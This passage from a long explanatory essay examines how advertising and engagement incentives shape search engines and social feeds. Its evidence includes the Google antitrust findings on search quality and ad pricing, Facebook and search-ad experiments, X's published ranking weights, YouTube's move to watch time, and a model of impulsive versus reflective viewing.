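
The argument applies to any business that earns more from some visits than from others. A search engine funded by subscriptions earns the same whichever result a person clicks, so it has no such reason to divert users. It could still save money by neglecting quality if its subscribers had no good alternative.

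Economists also describe advertising as a price that people pay in attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) build a model on this idea in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*. If a person spends *t* hours on posts and the platform adds *a* hours of advertisements per hour of posts, the visit takes *t*(1 + *a*) hours. If *a* is 0.1, an hour of posts takes 66 minutes with the advertisements included.

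In the model, a platform that maximises profit shows the most advertisements to the people least sensitive to them, and fewer to people whose presence keeps others on the platform. Real platforms also seem to vary the share of advertisements from person to person. Advertisements made up about 13% of the Facebook feeds that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recorded, and differences between people accounted for two-thirds of the daily variation in that share.

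A platform that shows too many advertisements loses activity. Engineers at LinkedIn call engagement and revenue "two critical, yet often conflicting objectives" (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*). But the comparison between advertisements and a price is imperfect, because an advertisement, unlike a fee, can be useful to the person who sees it. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether more advertisements leave people worse off.

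### How much quality Google could afford to lose

Competition protects users only if a company loses money when its service gets worse. In 2020, Google measured how much it would lose. It weakened some of its main ranking systems, including Navboost, for about three months, which lowered its quality score by one point. Pandu Nayak, the search executive, testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the one-point drop was associated with a fall of only 0.66% to 0.99% in global search revenue.

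The court concluded that Google could make its search engine significantly worse without losing much revenue, and treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power. It also cited Google's admission that, when changing its product, it doesn't consider whether users will go to other specific search providers. In the same statement, Google said it considers users' needs and knows that dissatisfied people will look for information elsewhere.

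Nayak warned that larger cuts in search quality might not have proportional effects. If Google made search much worse, he said, it might reach a point where it lost far more traffic.

Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, made a stronger public objection in May 2025. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he says that he set up the experiments and that the judge mistook big numbers for small ones. According to Moulton, people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse and more when results improve. He adds that both measures are noisy, so comparing them understates how strongly quality affects use. He also finds it perverse that a court would use tests Google ran to improve its product as evidence that it had little reason to improve it.

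Moulton is right that the sum is large. Google's advertising revenue was more than $146 billion in 2021, so a fall of 0.66% to 0.99% would cost it roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. By comparison, Google spent about $7 billion on search that year, excluding payments for default placement. The possible loss is a good reason to employ engineers who protect quality.

The court's reading also has merit, because a company weighs the loss from lower quality against what it could gain. A change to the page that raised revenue by 2% and lowered quality by one point would still be profitable. Few companies with strong rivals could remove the equivalent of two Wikipedias from their product and lose only 1% of their income.

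Three months may be too short to measure the full loss, since people change their habits slowly. Revenue might also have fallen less than use did if some people who couldn't find a good organic result clicked an advertisement instead. The experiment shows only what Google could have afforded to do, not that it made its results worse for everybody.

Evidence also suggests that Google responded to a rival. In 2017 it found that Bing's first result arrived sooner than its own 98% of the time. Google then started a programme to speed up its pages, which the court described as a success. Bing's share of searches was small even then, so Google may have acted as much from pride or concern for users as from fear of losing them.

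### Advertisers paid more and learned less

Brin and Page expected search engines to favour advertisers, but Google's advertisers have complaints too. The court found that the company had raised their prices without announcing it. The judge gave more weight to internal documents written at the time than to executives' later testimony.

By then Google's auction ranked advertisements by a formula slightly different from the well-known one:

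long-term value = bid × predicted click-through rate − β

The last term, β, is a deduction for blindness, people's tendency to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones. Google could also adjust the result with what its staff called "pricing knobs".

One of these, squashing, set the runner-up's click-through rate higher than Google actually predicted. In the earlier example of the bootmakers, A's $4.00 bid and 1% rate give it a score of 4 cents, and B wins and pays $1 a click to match that score. If Google treats A's rate as 1.25%, A's score rises to 5 cents and B has to pay $1.25. B still comes first and the searcher sees the same page, but Google earns 25% more from each click on B's ad.

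Google said that squashing was meant to give smaller advertisers a better chance. The court didn't accept that as the main reason, because Google showed the same advertisements on about 95% of queries after the change. The company also judged squashing by whether it raised revenue.

In 2019, Google introduced another auction setting, which occasionally swapped the scores of the top two advertisers at random. An advertiser that wanted to be sure of first place had to bid well above the runner-up. Experiments before launch suggested this would raise the price of a click on the top advertisement by about 5% to 6%, except on searches for a particular website. Google had also begun charging more for the extra links and text under some advertisements, which it had at first supplied free.

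Google expected advertisers to respond to higher prices by lowering their bids or spending less. In its tests, about half of the initial gain in revenue usually remained after they did. Google raised prices in small steps that advertisers could mistake for the auction's normal fluctuations. In its research, advertisers mostly attributed the changes to themselves, their competitors or the season.

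The court explained why Google needed monopoly power to raise ad prices this way. Suppose an advertiser would pay up to $9 for a click, but the auction price is $5. Google can adjust the auction to bring the price close to $9. If Google had a strong rival, the rival could offer the same click for $7 and win the advertiser.

Google replied that its advertisements had improved, so advertisers were paying less for what they got. Its expert pointed out that the click-through rate had risen from 10% in 2011 to more than 30% in 2021. The court agreed that a higher rate could mean better advertisements, but thought the growth of online shopping and mobile search might also explain the increase.

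People may also click an advertisement without realising what it is. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. Those who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer advertisements than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The advertisements were the same, so the difference came from the wording of the label. A rise in clicks is therefore weak evidence that advertisements have become more useful to users or advertisers.

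Google also gave advertisers less information about the clicks they bought. It used to report every query that led to a click on an advertisement, but in autumn 2020 it began leaving out queries with few showings. It cited privacy, although some of its employees doubted that reason. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of keywords hidden from it rose from about 5% to 20%. Advertisers use these reports to find and exclude irrelevant searches, so some kept paying for clicks they would otherwise have avoided.

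Google began matching advertisements to misspelled versions of advertisers' keywords, so a company that bid on "waterproof boots" would also enter the auction for "waterprof boots". Advertisers responsible for about a quarter of Google's advertising revenue opted out, but Google removed that option in 2014. Wider matching brings more bidders into each auction, which tends to raise the price.

None of this shows directly that searchers were worse off. Higher advertising costs may lead to higher prices in shops, but the court did not estimate this effect.

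In 2020 Google even changed several pricing settings to increase what advertisers paid on navigational queries, in which people are looking for a particular website, as in Brin and Page's airline example. It planned to spread the increase over 18 months so that advertisers had time to adjust.

### Pressure to raise queries

Google aimed to increase its search revenue by about 20% each year, and it came close to or exceeded that every year from 2010 to 2018. When it feared missing a target, it declared a "Code Yellow" and made launches that raised revenue through pricing the top priority.

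Google can meet a revenue target by raising prices or by getting people to search more. Emails from early 2019, which the government used as evidence at the trial, record a dispute about the second method. Search revenue was behind target, and executives wanted more queries because each one is a chance to show advertisements. Ben Gomes, who then ran search, complained that his team was getting too close to the money. He pointed out that Google could easily increase queries in the short term by treating users badly, for example by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements.

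The number of queries is a reasonable measure of usefulness while engineers are trying to help people, but it can also rise because the results are bad. If Google stopped correcting spelling, for example, someone who typed "waterprof hiking boots" would have to search again, and Google would count two queries and have two chances to sell a click.

Gomes gave these as examples of what Google should not do. The emails don't show that Google did any of them, but they are good evidence that revenue pressure reached the people responsible for search quality. Moulton describes a strict barrier that keeps revenue figures from people who work on ranking. He says he never learned how his own experiments affected advertising income, and that his team tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative. Both accounts could be true, since executives can argue about revenue while engineers below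 them never see the figures.

The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, claiming that it crowded its search results with paid listings, many of them irrelevant, and pushed down the products that shoppers were looking for. According to the complaint, Amazon's staff called irrelevant advertisements "defects", and its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because the advertising brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales. The plaintiffs also allege that sellers then had to buy advertisements to be seen, and that shoppers bore some of the cost through higher prices.

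That would be a clear case of diverted search, with Amazon weighing the extra income per visit against the harm to its shop. It would also be surprising, because Amazon earns money when a shopper buys something and so has a stronger reason than Google to show the right product first. If irrelevant advertisements were profitable even there, shoppers must have had few other places to shop or been slow to leave.

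Amazon denies the claims, which remain unproven. The judge let most of the case proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

### Google's study of advertisement blindness

Experiments that change the number of advertisements give more encouraging results. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group measured whether people learn to ignore advertisements.

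People's clicks reflect both what they have learned and what they are seeing at the moment, and the two are hard to separate. If a group clicks more advertisements because it sees more of them, the extra clicks could hide a growing reluctance to click. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore ended the treatment after a few months and showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from past experience.

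They also found a way to track the learning as it happened. Each day they showed the changed page to a new random set of browsers, for that day only. These users saw the same page as the long-term group but had almost no history with it. If the long-term group clicked less than the one-day group, it had learned to ignore the ads.

In an invented example, an extra advertisement raises revenue by 2% immediately but loses money in the long run, because after three months people who have been seeing it click 3% less than newcomers who see the same page.

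*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the same research, found that people learned from the quality of the advertisements they saw, becoming more willing to click after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages and less willing after seeing poor ones. Google had already changed its auction in 2011 to take account of the long-term effect of showing an advertisement, which β accounts for in the formula. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the reduction was good for both users and the business.

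This is strong evidence against the idea that a company funded by advertising will always add more advertisements. Google gave up immediate income after its tests showed that showing more advertisements per page would reduce its income later. The same evidence shows that Google had been running more advertisements on mobile pages than was good even for its own business.

However, the tests measured how willing people were to click advertisements in future, because Google's income depends on that. They would detect harm to users only if it made them click fewer advertisements. If someone clicked just as often but took longer to find an organic result, the tests would not count the delay as a loss. Hohnhold and colleagues also found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict than those of changes in the quality or number of advertisements. The model might therefore fail to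 predict the effect of a design that makes advertisements resemble organic results.

Google and its users both benefit when Google removes advertisements that lose money in the long run. Their interests can conflict when an advertisement annoys people slightly but remains profitable. The cut in mobile advertising also came before the price increases of 2017 to 2020, so it is not evidence of how Google behaved once it had found other ways to raise revenue.

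### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a small random group of users on a version with almost no advertisements. The company assigns people to this holdout group when they open an account and doesn't tell them. By 2022 the group contained 0.5% of all users, and some members had been in it for nearly nine years.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to estimate how much worse off advertisements make the people who see them. They surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries and asked each whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a sum between $5 and $100. The offer was real for a randomly chosen 2%, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

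The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook for a month, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The 91-cent difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month for people who see advertisements to a gain of $1.25. Any harm to the typical user is therefore probably small compared with the value of Facebook, though a dollar or two a month would add up across hundreds of millions of people.

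People who saw advertisements also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the advertisements may have drawn them to other sites.

Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta during the study, which is a reason for caution, but the random assignment and real offers make the basic result credible. A more serious limit is that the survey reached only people still using Facebook. If advertisements had driven away the people who disliked them most, those left in the ordinary group would tend to be more tolerant of advertisements, and the comparison would understate the harm.

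The holdout measures the harm from seeing advertisements, which is only part of the harm that Brin and Page predicted. It does not show what Facebook would be like if it didn't depend on advertising. Both groups use a service designed by the same company, with feeds ranked by systems it built while earning its money from advertisements. If that dependence made the feed worse, it did so for both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

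Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reached a similar result without relying on Meta. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For some of them, the extension cut the number of advertisements they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, these people spent only 6% more time on the site, and the payment they wanted for giving it up didn't change detectably.

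For another group, the extension replaced each person's advertisements with ones chosen for somebody else. These people clicked far fewer advertisements and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. Well-matched advertisements seem to keep people on Facebook longer, although poorer matching didn't change how much people valued the service either.

Simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users would be better off with advertising than with a compulsory subscription, because they dislike paying much more than they dislike advertisements. The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion assumes the quality of posts would be the same under both, and cite their own earlier research on how pursuing engagement can lead platforms to favour toxic content.

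How much advertising people appear to tolerate also depends on the service and on how long a test lasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which people listened less as the number of audio advertisements rose, and some switched to a paid subscription. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested. Facebook users seem much less sensitive, perhaps because they can scroll past an advertisement in their feed, while a listener has to wait for an audio advertisement to finish.

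### A search engine with fewer advertisements

The most direct test in search points in the opposite direction from Brin and Page. In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2020), Sahni and Zhang analysed an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a widely used but unnamed search engine. For two months, half of them saw the usual page. For the rest, the engine moved 17% of the advertisements in the main column to the side, where they were less prominent, as Kinni reports in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (2024).

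In Sahni and Zhang's 2020 draft, people shown the usual number of advertisements made 2.47% more searches than people shown fewer. They also clicked 4.2% more advertisements and 0.78% fewer organic results. If the extra advertisements had been a nuisance, the people who saw them should have used the search engine less.

More searches can also mean that people are having trouble finding things, as Gomes's example shows, so Sahni and Zhang looked for signs of this. The difference continued after the experiment ended, even though both groups then saw the same page. It was also larger among people who had previously used the engine to look for one of its rivals. These people knew about an alternative and could easily have left, but they searched more when shown additional advertisements. These checks make it fairly unlikely that frustration explains the result.

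Sahni and Zhang think the advertisements helped because they led people to new websites. Organic rankings depend on links and past clicks, which a new site hasn't had time to collect, but an owner who knows the site is useful can pay for it to appear. With the usual number of advertisements, the newest tenth of websites received 10% more traffic. Brin and Page had allowed for this when they made an exception for advertisers with something new to sell.

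The result applies to a modest change in advertising on a search engine that had to compete for users, and the advertisements that moved had passed the engine's quality standard. It does not show that people would welcome a page with twice as many advertisements, or that a company with 90% of the market would choose them as carefully.

How much people use a search engine is also an incomplete measure of how much they benefit from it. A shopper can click an advertisement, overpay for boots and return to the same engine the next week without learning that a cheaper pair was listed further down. People give less favourable answers when researchers ask them directly. Sahni and Zhang cite a survey in which 76% of American adults called search advertisements annoying and 33% called them helpful.

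Like the Facebook studies, this experiment changes the advertisements but not the company's source of income. A proper test of Brin and Page's prediction would compare two search engines of similar quality, one funded by advertising and the other by its users. Neeva, a small search company, tried to provide the second kind through subscriptions but closed within four years. Google blamed the subscription model, but the court thought that Neeva's lack of access to browsers and phones had contributed significantly, so its failure is weak evidence about which kind of engine people would have preferred.

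## What it means to optimise for engagement

Facebook, YouTube and X rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Removing the advertisements from Facebook would not change the order of the other posts. If this ranking keeps people on the site longer, the company can show them more advertisements without increasing their share of the feed.

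### The scoring formula

Engagement-based ranking gives each candidate post a score for one particular viewer:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability that the viewer takes it)

The sum includes every action the company counts. A model estimates the probability of each action from implicit feedback on earlier posts, and the company chooses the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes estimating the probabilities as forecasting and choosing the weights as a judgement about how much each reaction is worth.

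Suppose the software has to rank two posts for a viewer. Post A, a photograph of a mountain at dawn, has a 10% chance of getting a like from that viewer and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B, a claim that waterproof boots are a waste of money, has a 4% chance of each.

| Weights | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 1 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 |
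| Like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 |

The predictions about the viewer are the same in every row. The first pair of weights produces a tie. The second pair, which Twitter (now X) published in 2023, gives the argument about boots three times the score of the photograph. The third pair comes from X's August 2026 release.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code, explains that each weight multiplies the chance that the viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. Many people missed this when X gave a report (a complaint that a post breaks the rules) a weight of −234 in August 2026. They divided that by 0.5, the weight of a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the chance that this viewer would report post B were one in a thousand, the post's score would fall by 0.234, from 0.22 to just below zero,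 and the photograph would come first.

Rare actions also need large weights to have much effect. If a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, a typical post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would gain 0.025 from likes and only 0.01 from replies. A list of weights alone therefore doesn't show which action affects scores most.

Because the score is a sum, one kind of reaction can make up for another, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". With the August weights, the photograph would score as high as the argument if its chance of a like rose to 34%, even if it were no more likely to start a conversation. Li and Gao propose reducing a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotations pass a threshold, reasoning that writing a response takes more thought than pressing a button. That is true of some replies, but others, such as insults, take only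 a few seconds to type.

### X's published weights

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter had to publish the formula's weights separately because it changed them often and stored them outside the code. The highest weight, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, according to the list in Social Media Today.

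In January 2026 X published a new version of its feed algorithm, built around a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) adapted from the Grok language model. It based its predictions on the last 128 posts a person had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explains that by May the developers had removed every hand-designed feature. The score was still a weighted sum, but X didn't publish the new weights until August.

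| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The August figures come from Social Media Today. The older figure for reports comes from *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a newsletter article about the May release.

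404 Media reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that X once set its ranking to favour replies but said it no longer does. The cut in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 supports him. But the August code also adds 15 to that weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, which brings it to 20, higher than in 2023.

Narayanan found no sign in 2023 that Twitter predicted how long someone would pause over a post while scrolling. He approved, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. In August 2026, however, X gave a weight of 0.004 to each second it expected a person to spend looking at a post. If X doesn't scale the predicted seconds first, 30 seconds add 0.12 to the post's score, more than double what post A gets from its 10% chance of a like.

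X adjusts the weighted sum to get a post's final score. It multiplies the sum by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and reduces it for each further post by the same author, to 62.5% of its value for the second and 43.75% for the third. After ranking, X can move posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable material.

X has continued to adjust the weights, and by early December it had raised the weight for a like to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" from about 43 in August to almost 56. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count towards its rank, though one switch that controls this is missing from the public code. The labels suggest that people had learned to collect replies for their own sake.

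Published code has limits as evidence. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced an earlier version, released in 2025, backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it relied on a model, list or setting that X had not released. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. The August release added the weights, but X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop spammers from evading them, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Grok's part in deciding which posts to favour also remains unclear, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*.

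Someone also has to set the weights, deciding, for example, that a reply is worth 5 and not 13.5. X's *Conversations Recommendations*, a help page about the order of replies beneath a post, describes a grid search, in which X tries many combinations of weights and keeps the one that does best on "overall active minutes". At least in that part of the product, X uses the weights that kept people active for longest, rather than weights based on anyone's opinion about the value of conversation.

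### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube had faced a similar choice earlier. When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, his team mainly aimed to increase video views. It used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views rose quickly. But people hopped between videos without finishing them, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

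In March 2012, YouTube (2012) announced that its related and recommended videos would start to favour watch time, the number of minutes people spend viewing. Views fell by about 20% in a single day, according to VideoNuze. That August, YouTube told video creators that it wanted to promote what viewers actually watched over what they "click on and then abandon". Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that YouTube had applied the same principle to search by October.

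Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports that the average time watched per video rose early on, from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, while total time on the site fell. The higher average is limited evidence of success, because it would also rise if YouTube simply stopped showing people the videos they would have abandoned after a few seconds, even if nobody watched anything for longer. The fall in total time tells us more about YouTube's motives, because the company accepted less viewing, and presumably fewer advertisements, in the hope of a larger audience later. It told its video makers that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do".

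Ranking by watch time solved the problem of misleading titles but favoured longer videos. For example, someone learning to re-lace a boot might watch a 90-second clip that shows the knot clearly, which generates a minute and a half of watch time. A ten-minute video that reaches the knot halfway through generates five minutes and teaches the viewer the same thing.

YouTube later began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos they had watched from one to five stars. Goodrow wrote on the company's blog in 2021 that YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most people never receive a survey, YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. This is a better target than minutes alone because viewers can give a low rating to a video they regret watching. But for most viewings, the satisfaction score is still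 a guess based on behaviour, and its accuracy depends on how closely people who answer surveys resemble those who don't.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed's new target would be "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, which it would favour over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He presented the change as better for people's well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, from internal documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook had also been worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

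According to the same report, Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. It then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a post with one like and two long, angry comments would earn 61 points, one more than a post with 60 likes.

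Facebook's own researchers soon found that misinformation and abusive material were unusually common among reshared posts, and that some publishers and political parties had turned to angrier material because it now spread further. A Facebook engineering executive told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage.

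Facebook changed the formula piecemeal. By spring 2020 it had stopped using predicted reshares by long chains of people to boost posts about politics and health. Staff proposed extending this change to other subjects, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not do so if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also reduced the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before, the newspaper reported.

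These two decisions are consistent. Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking, which did not reduce activity, and declined a broader change that might have. A company can revise its proxy many times in response to evidence of harm and still choose which revisions to keep by their effect on overall engagement.

### Engagement and related measures

Engagement can accompany both satisfaction and addiction, but it is distinct from them, although companies often describe it as satisfaction and critics as addiction.

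| Quantity | How a company could measure it | A case where it differs from engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Asking people whether their time was well spent | A short clip solves the viewer's problem and they leave |
| Long-term retention | Checking who still uses the service a year later | Daily alerts increase visits this month and wear people out by summer |
| Advertising revenue | Adding up income | More advertisements raise income while people spend less time |
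| Compulsive use | Asking who has tried to cut down and failed | A person spends hours talking to distant relatives and is glad of it |

Retention is the closest of these to what a business needs, but engineers who want to test a change within a month can't wait for it to be measured. It can also be high among people who dislike a service. Someone may keep an account for years because their walking club organises its trips there.

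Compulsive use is the hardest to identify from usage records. Someone who is watching poker videos but would rather be asleep has the same viewing record as someone on holiday who is enjoying every hand, so a rule that treated all heavy use as harmful would misjudge the second viewer. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask them or look for behaviour that suggests a struggle, such as deleting the app and reinstalling it two days later.

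### How engagement makes money

For a service that lives on advertising, income can be broken down as

income = hours of use × advertisements per hour × income per advertisement

Suppose a person scrolls past 200 items an hour, of which 25 are advertisements, and the platform earns $10 for every thousand advertisements shown. It would then earn 25 cents an hour from that person, and ten extra minutes a day would add about $15 a year. Across a billion people, that would be about $15 billion a year. *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from the video analytics company Tubular Labs, likewise notes that longer viewing gives YouTube more places to put advertisements.

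But the three quantities don't move independently. Showing more advertisements can lower the price of each one if advertisers' budgets stay the same, and an hour spent comparing boots is worth more to a bootmaker than an hour spent watching cartoons. Income can also rise without users spending more time. Meta earned $46.6 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2025, and PPC Land attributes part of the growth in that income to better recommendations, which made advertisements lead to sales or other results 5% more often on Instagram and 3% more often on Facebook. In early 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut use of Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, roughly two minutes for each daily user. The company's revenue still grew by more than a third that year.

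Facebook's experience with notifications shows that engagement today can also conflict with engagement next year. Notifications easily prompt visits, and Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that someone will open the app among the predictions the system uses to decide what to send. When Facebook sent one group of people only a few notifications, they visited less often at first. An ordinary short A/B test would have ended at that point, with results clearly in favour of sending more.

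Facebook's analysts said they had "a hunch that such a trade-off should be avoidable" (quoted in *Analytics at Meta*, 2023), and they kept the experiment running for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those who received the usual number. The analysts' explanation was that people who are interrupted less are more satisfied and come back on their own. Yan's *Push Notifications* describes another likely cause. People annoyed by irrelevant alerts may switch them all off, and the company then can't send them even the alerts they would have wanted.

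Instagram used to choose notifications by their expected click-through rate, which favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Someone who checks Instagram every morning at eight will often click an alert that arrives at 7:59, but the alert has achieved nothing. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference sending each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

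These results suggest that a company maximising engagement need not always pester its users, since pestering can reduce engagement. They are weaker evidence that the company puts satisfaction first, because Facebook's analysts recommended fewer notifications after finding that use went up. If people had been happier but used Facebook 5% less, the company would have had to choose between satisfaction and engagement, and the experiment does not show which it would have chosen.

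Engagement also matters to businesses that don't sell advertisements. Netflix tracked how much its members watched long before it introduced a cheaper subscription with advertising in 2022, because people who stop watching tend to stop paying. In April 2024 it told shareholders that time spent was its "best proxy for customer satisfaction". The incentive is weaker than Facebook's, since a subscriber who watches one good film a week pays the same as one who watches every night, and costs less to serve. But if engineers at a subscription service choose between two versions by hours watched, they will make many of the same choices as engineers at YouTube, including favouring the ten-minute video about the boot.

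## Whether engagement measures what users want

Engineers who choose between two versions of a service by hours watched assume that people watch what they want to watch. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices revealed preferences. These often differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

### The case for trusting clicks

Suppose a man says in a survey that he wants more documentaries, then spends every evening watching cookery contests. He gave up nothing by answering, and may have wanted to sound serious, but he gave up an hour a night to watch the contests. Economists tend to trust the choice over the answer, partly because answers may not predict behaviour, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A company that overrode the man's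 choices would also have to decide what he ought to watch.

Critics have sometimes blamed recommendation software for choices that people made themselves. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through their own subscriptions or links on other websites, though many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

A click can reflect a preference only about things the person can see. Someone scrolling past two headlines can't tell which publisher checked its facts, so clicking on one doesn't show whether they care about accuracy. *The Missing Link*, an article about improving what people read online, makes this point about unfamiliar sources in particular.

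People can also choose something late at night that they would have refused earlier in the day. A man who stays up watching poker when he would rather be asleep has two conflicting preferences, but his viewing record shows only his preference for watching poker.

### One viewer with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely refill it.

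In the model, each viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self will probably waste.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
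- W is the value of whatever else the viewer could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a video carries the impulsive self on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the viewer opens the app, the averages are

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

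The first part of each formula covers the videos watched while the reflective self is interested. The second covers those watched after it has lost interest, which have no value to it and each subtract W.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The viewer then wants ten videos on average, and each leaves her better off by 0.5. The company tries three changes.

| Version | Videos she wants | Videos after that | Total watched | Net benefit |
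|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 0.929) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 if she opened it | −4, so she stays away |

In an A/B test that counted videos, the second and third versions would score the same, each 40% above the original. Yet one raises her benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. If the company keeps making its videos harder to stop, she watches more until p reaches about 0.83, where she watches 15 videos and gains nothing. Beyond that point, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where the benefit reaches zero.

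Moreish videos can also be better. Suppose their value v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the viewer's benefit rises from 5 to 6, and engagement rises too. After that her benefit falls, but the session keeps getting longer until it reaches nearly 19 videos. A company that had seen benefit and engagement rise together at first could not tell from its viewing figures that the benefit had started to fall.

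The company in this model sells no advertisements and wants its users to be happy, but it can see only how long they stay, so it can still mistake time spent for happiness. The same feature can also help or harm users depending on the content. Autoplay is like a host who keeps refilling guests' bowls, which is fine with salad but not with junk food.

The model shows only that engagement could mislead about what users want. It also treats what viewers want on reflection as what they really want, which is debatable. Someone who plans to study Italian every evening but watches comedies instead may have made a bad plan.

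The model also assumes that the viewer correctly foresees how much time she will waste and that she loses nothing by staying away. Anyone in the model who opens the app can therefore expect to gain from it overall, which limits how much harm the model can describe. These assumptions may not hold for real users, who could end up worse off overall.

### What people will pay to use their phones less

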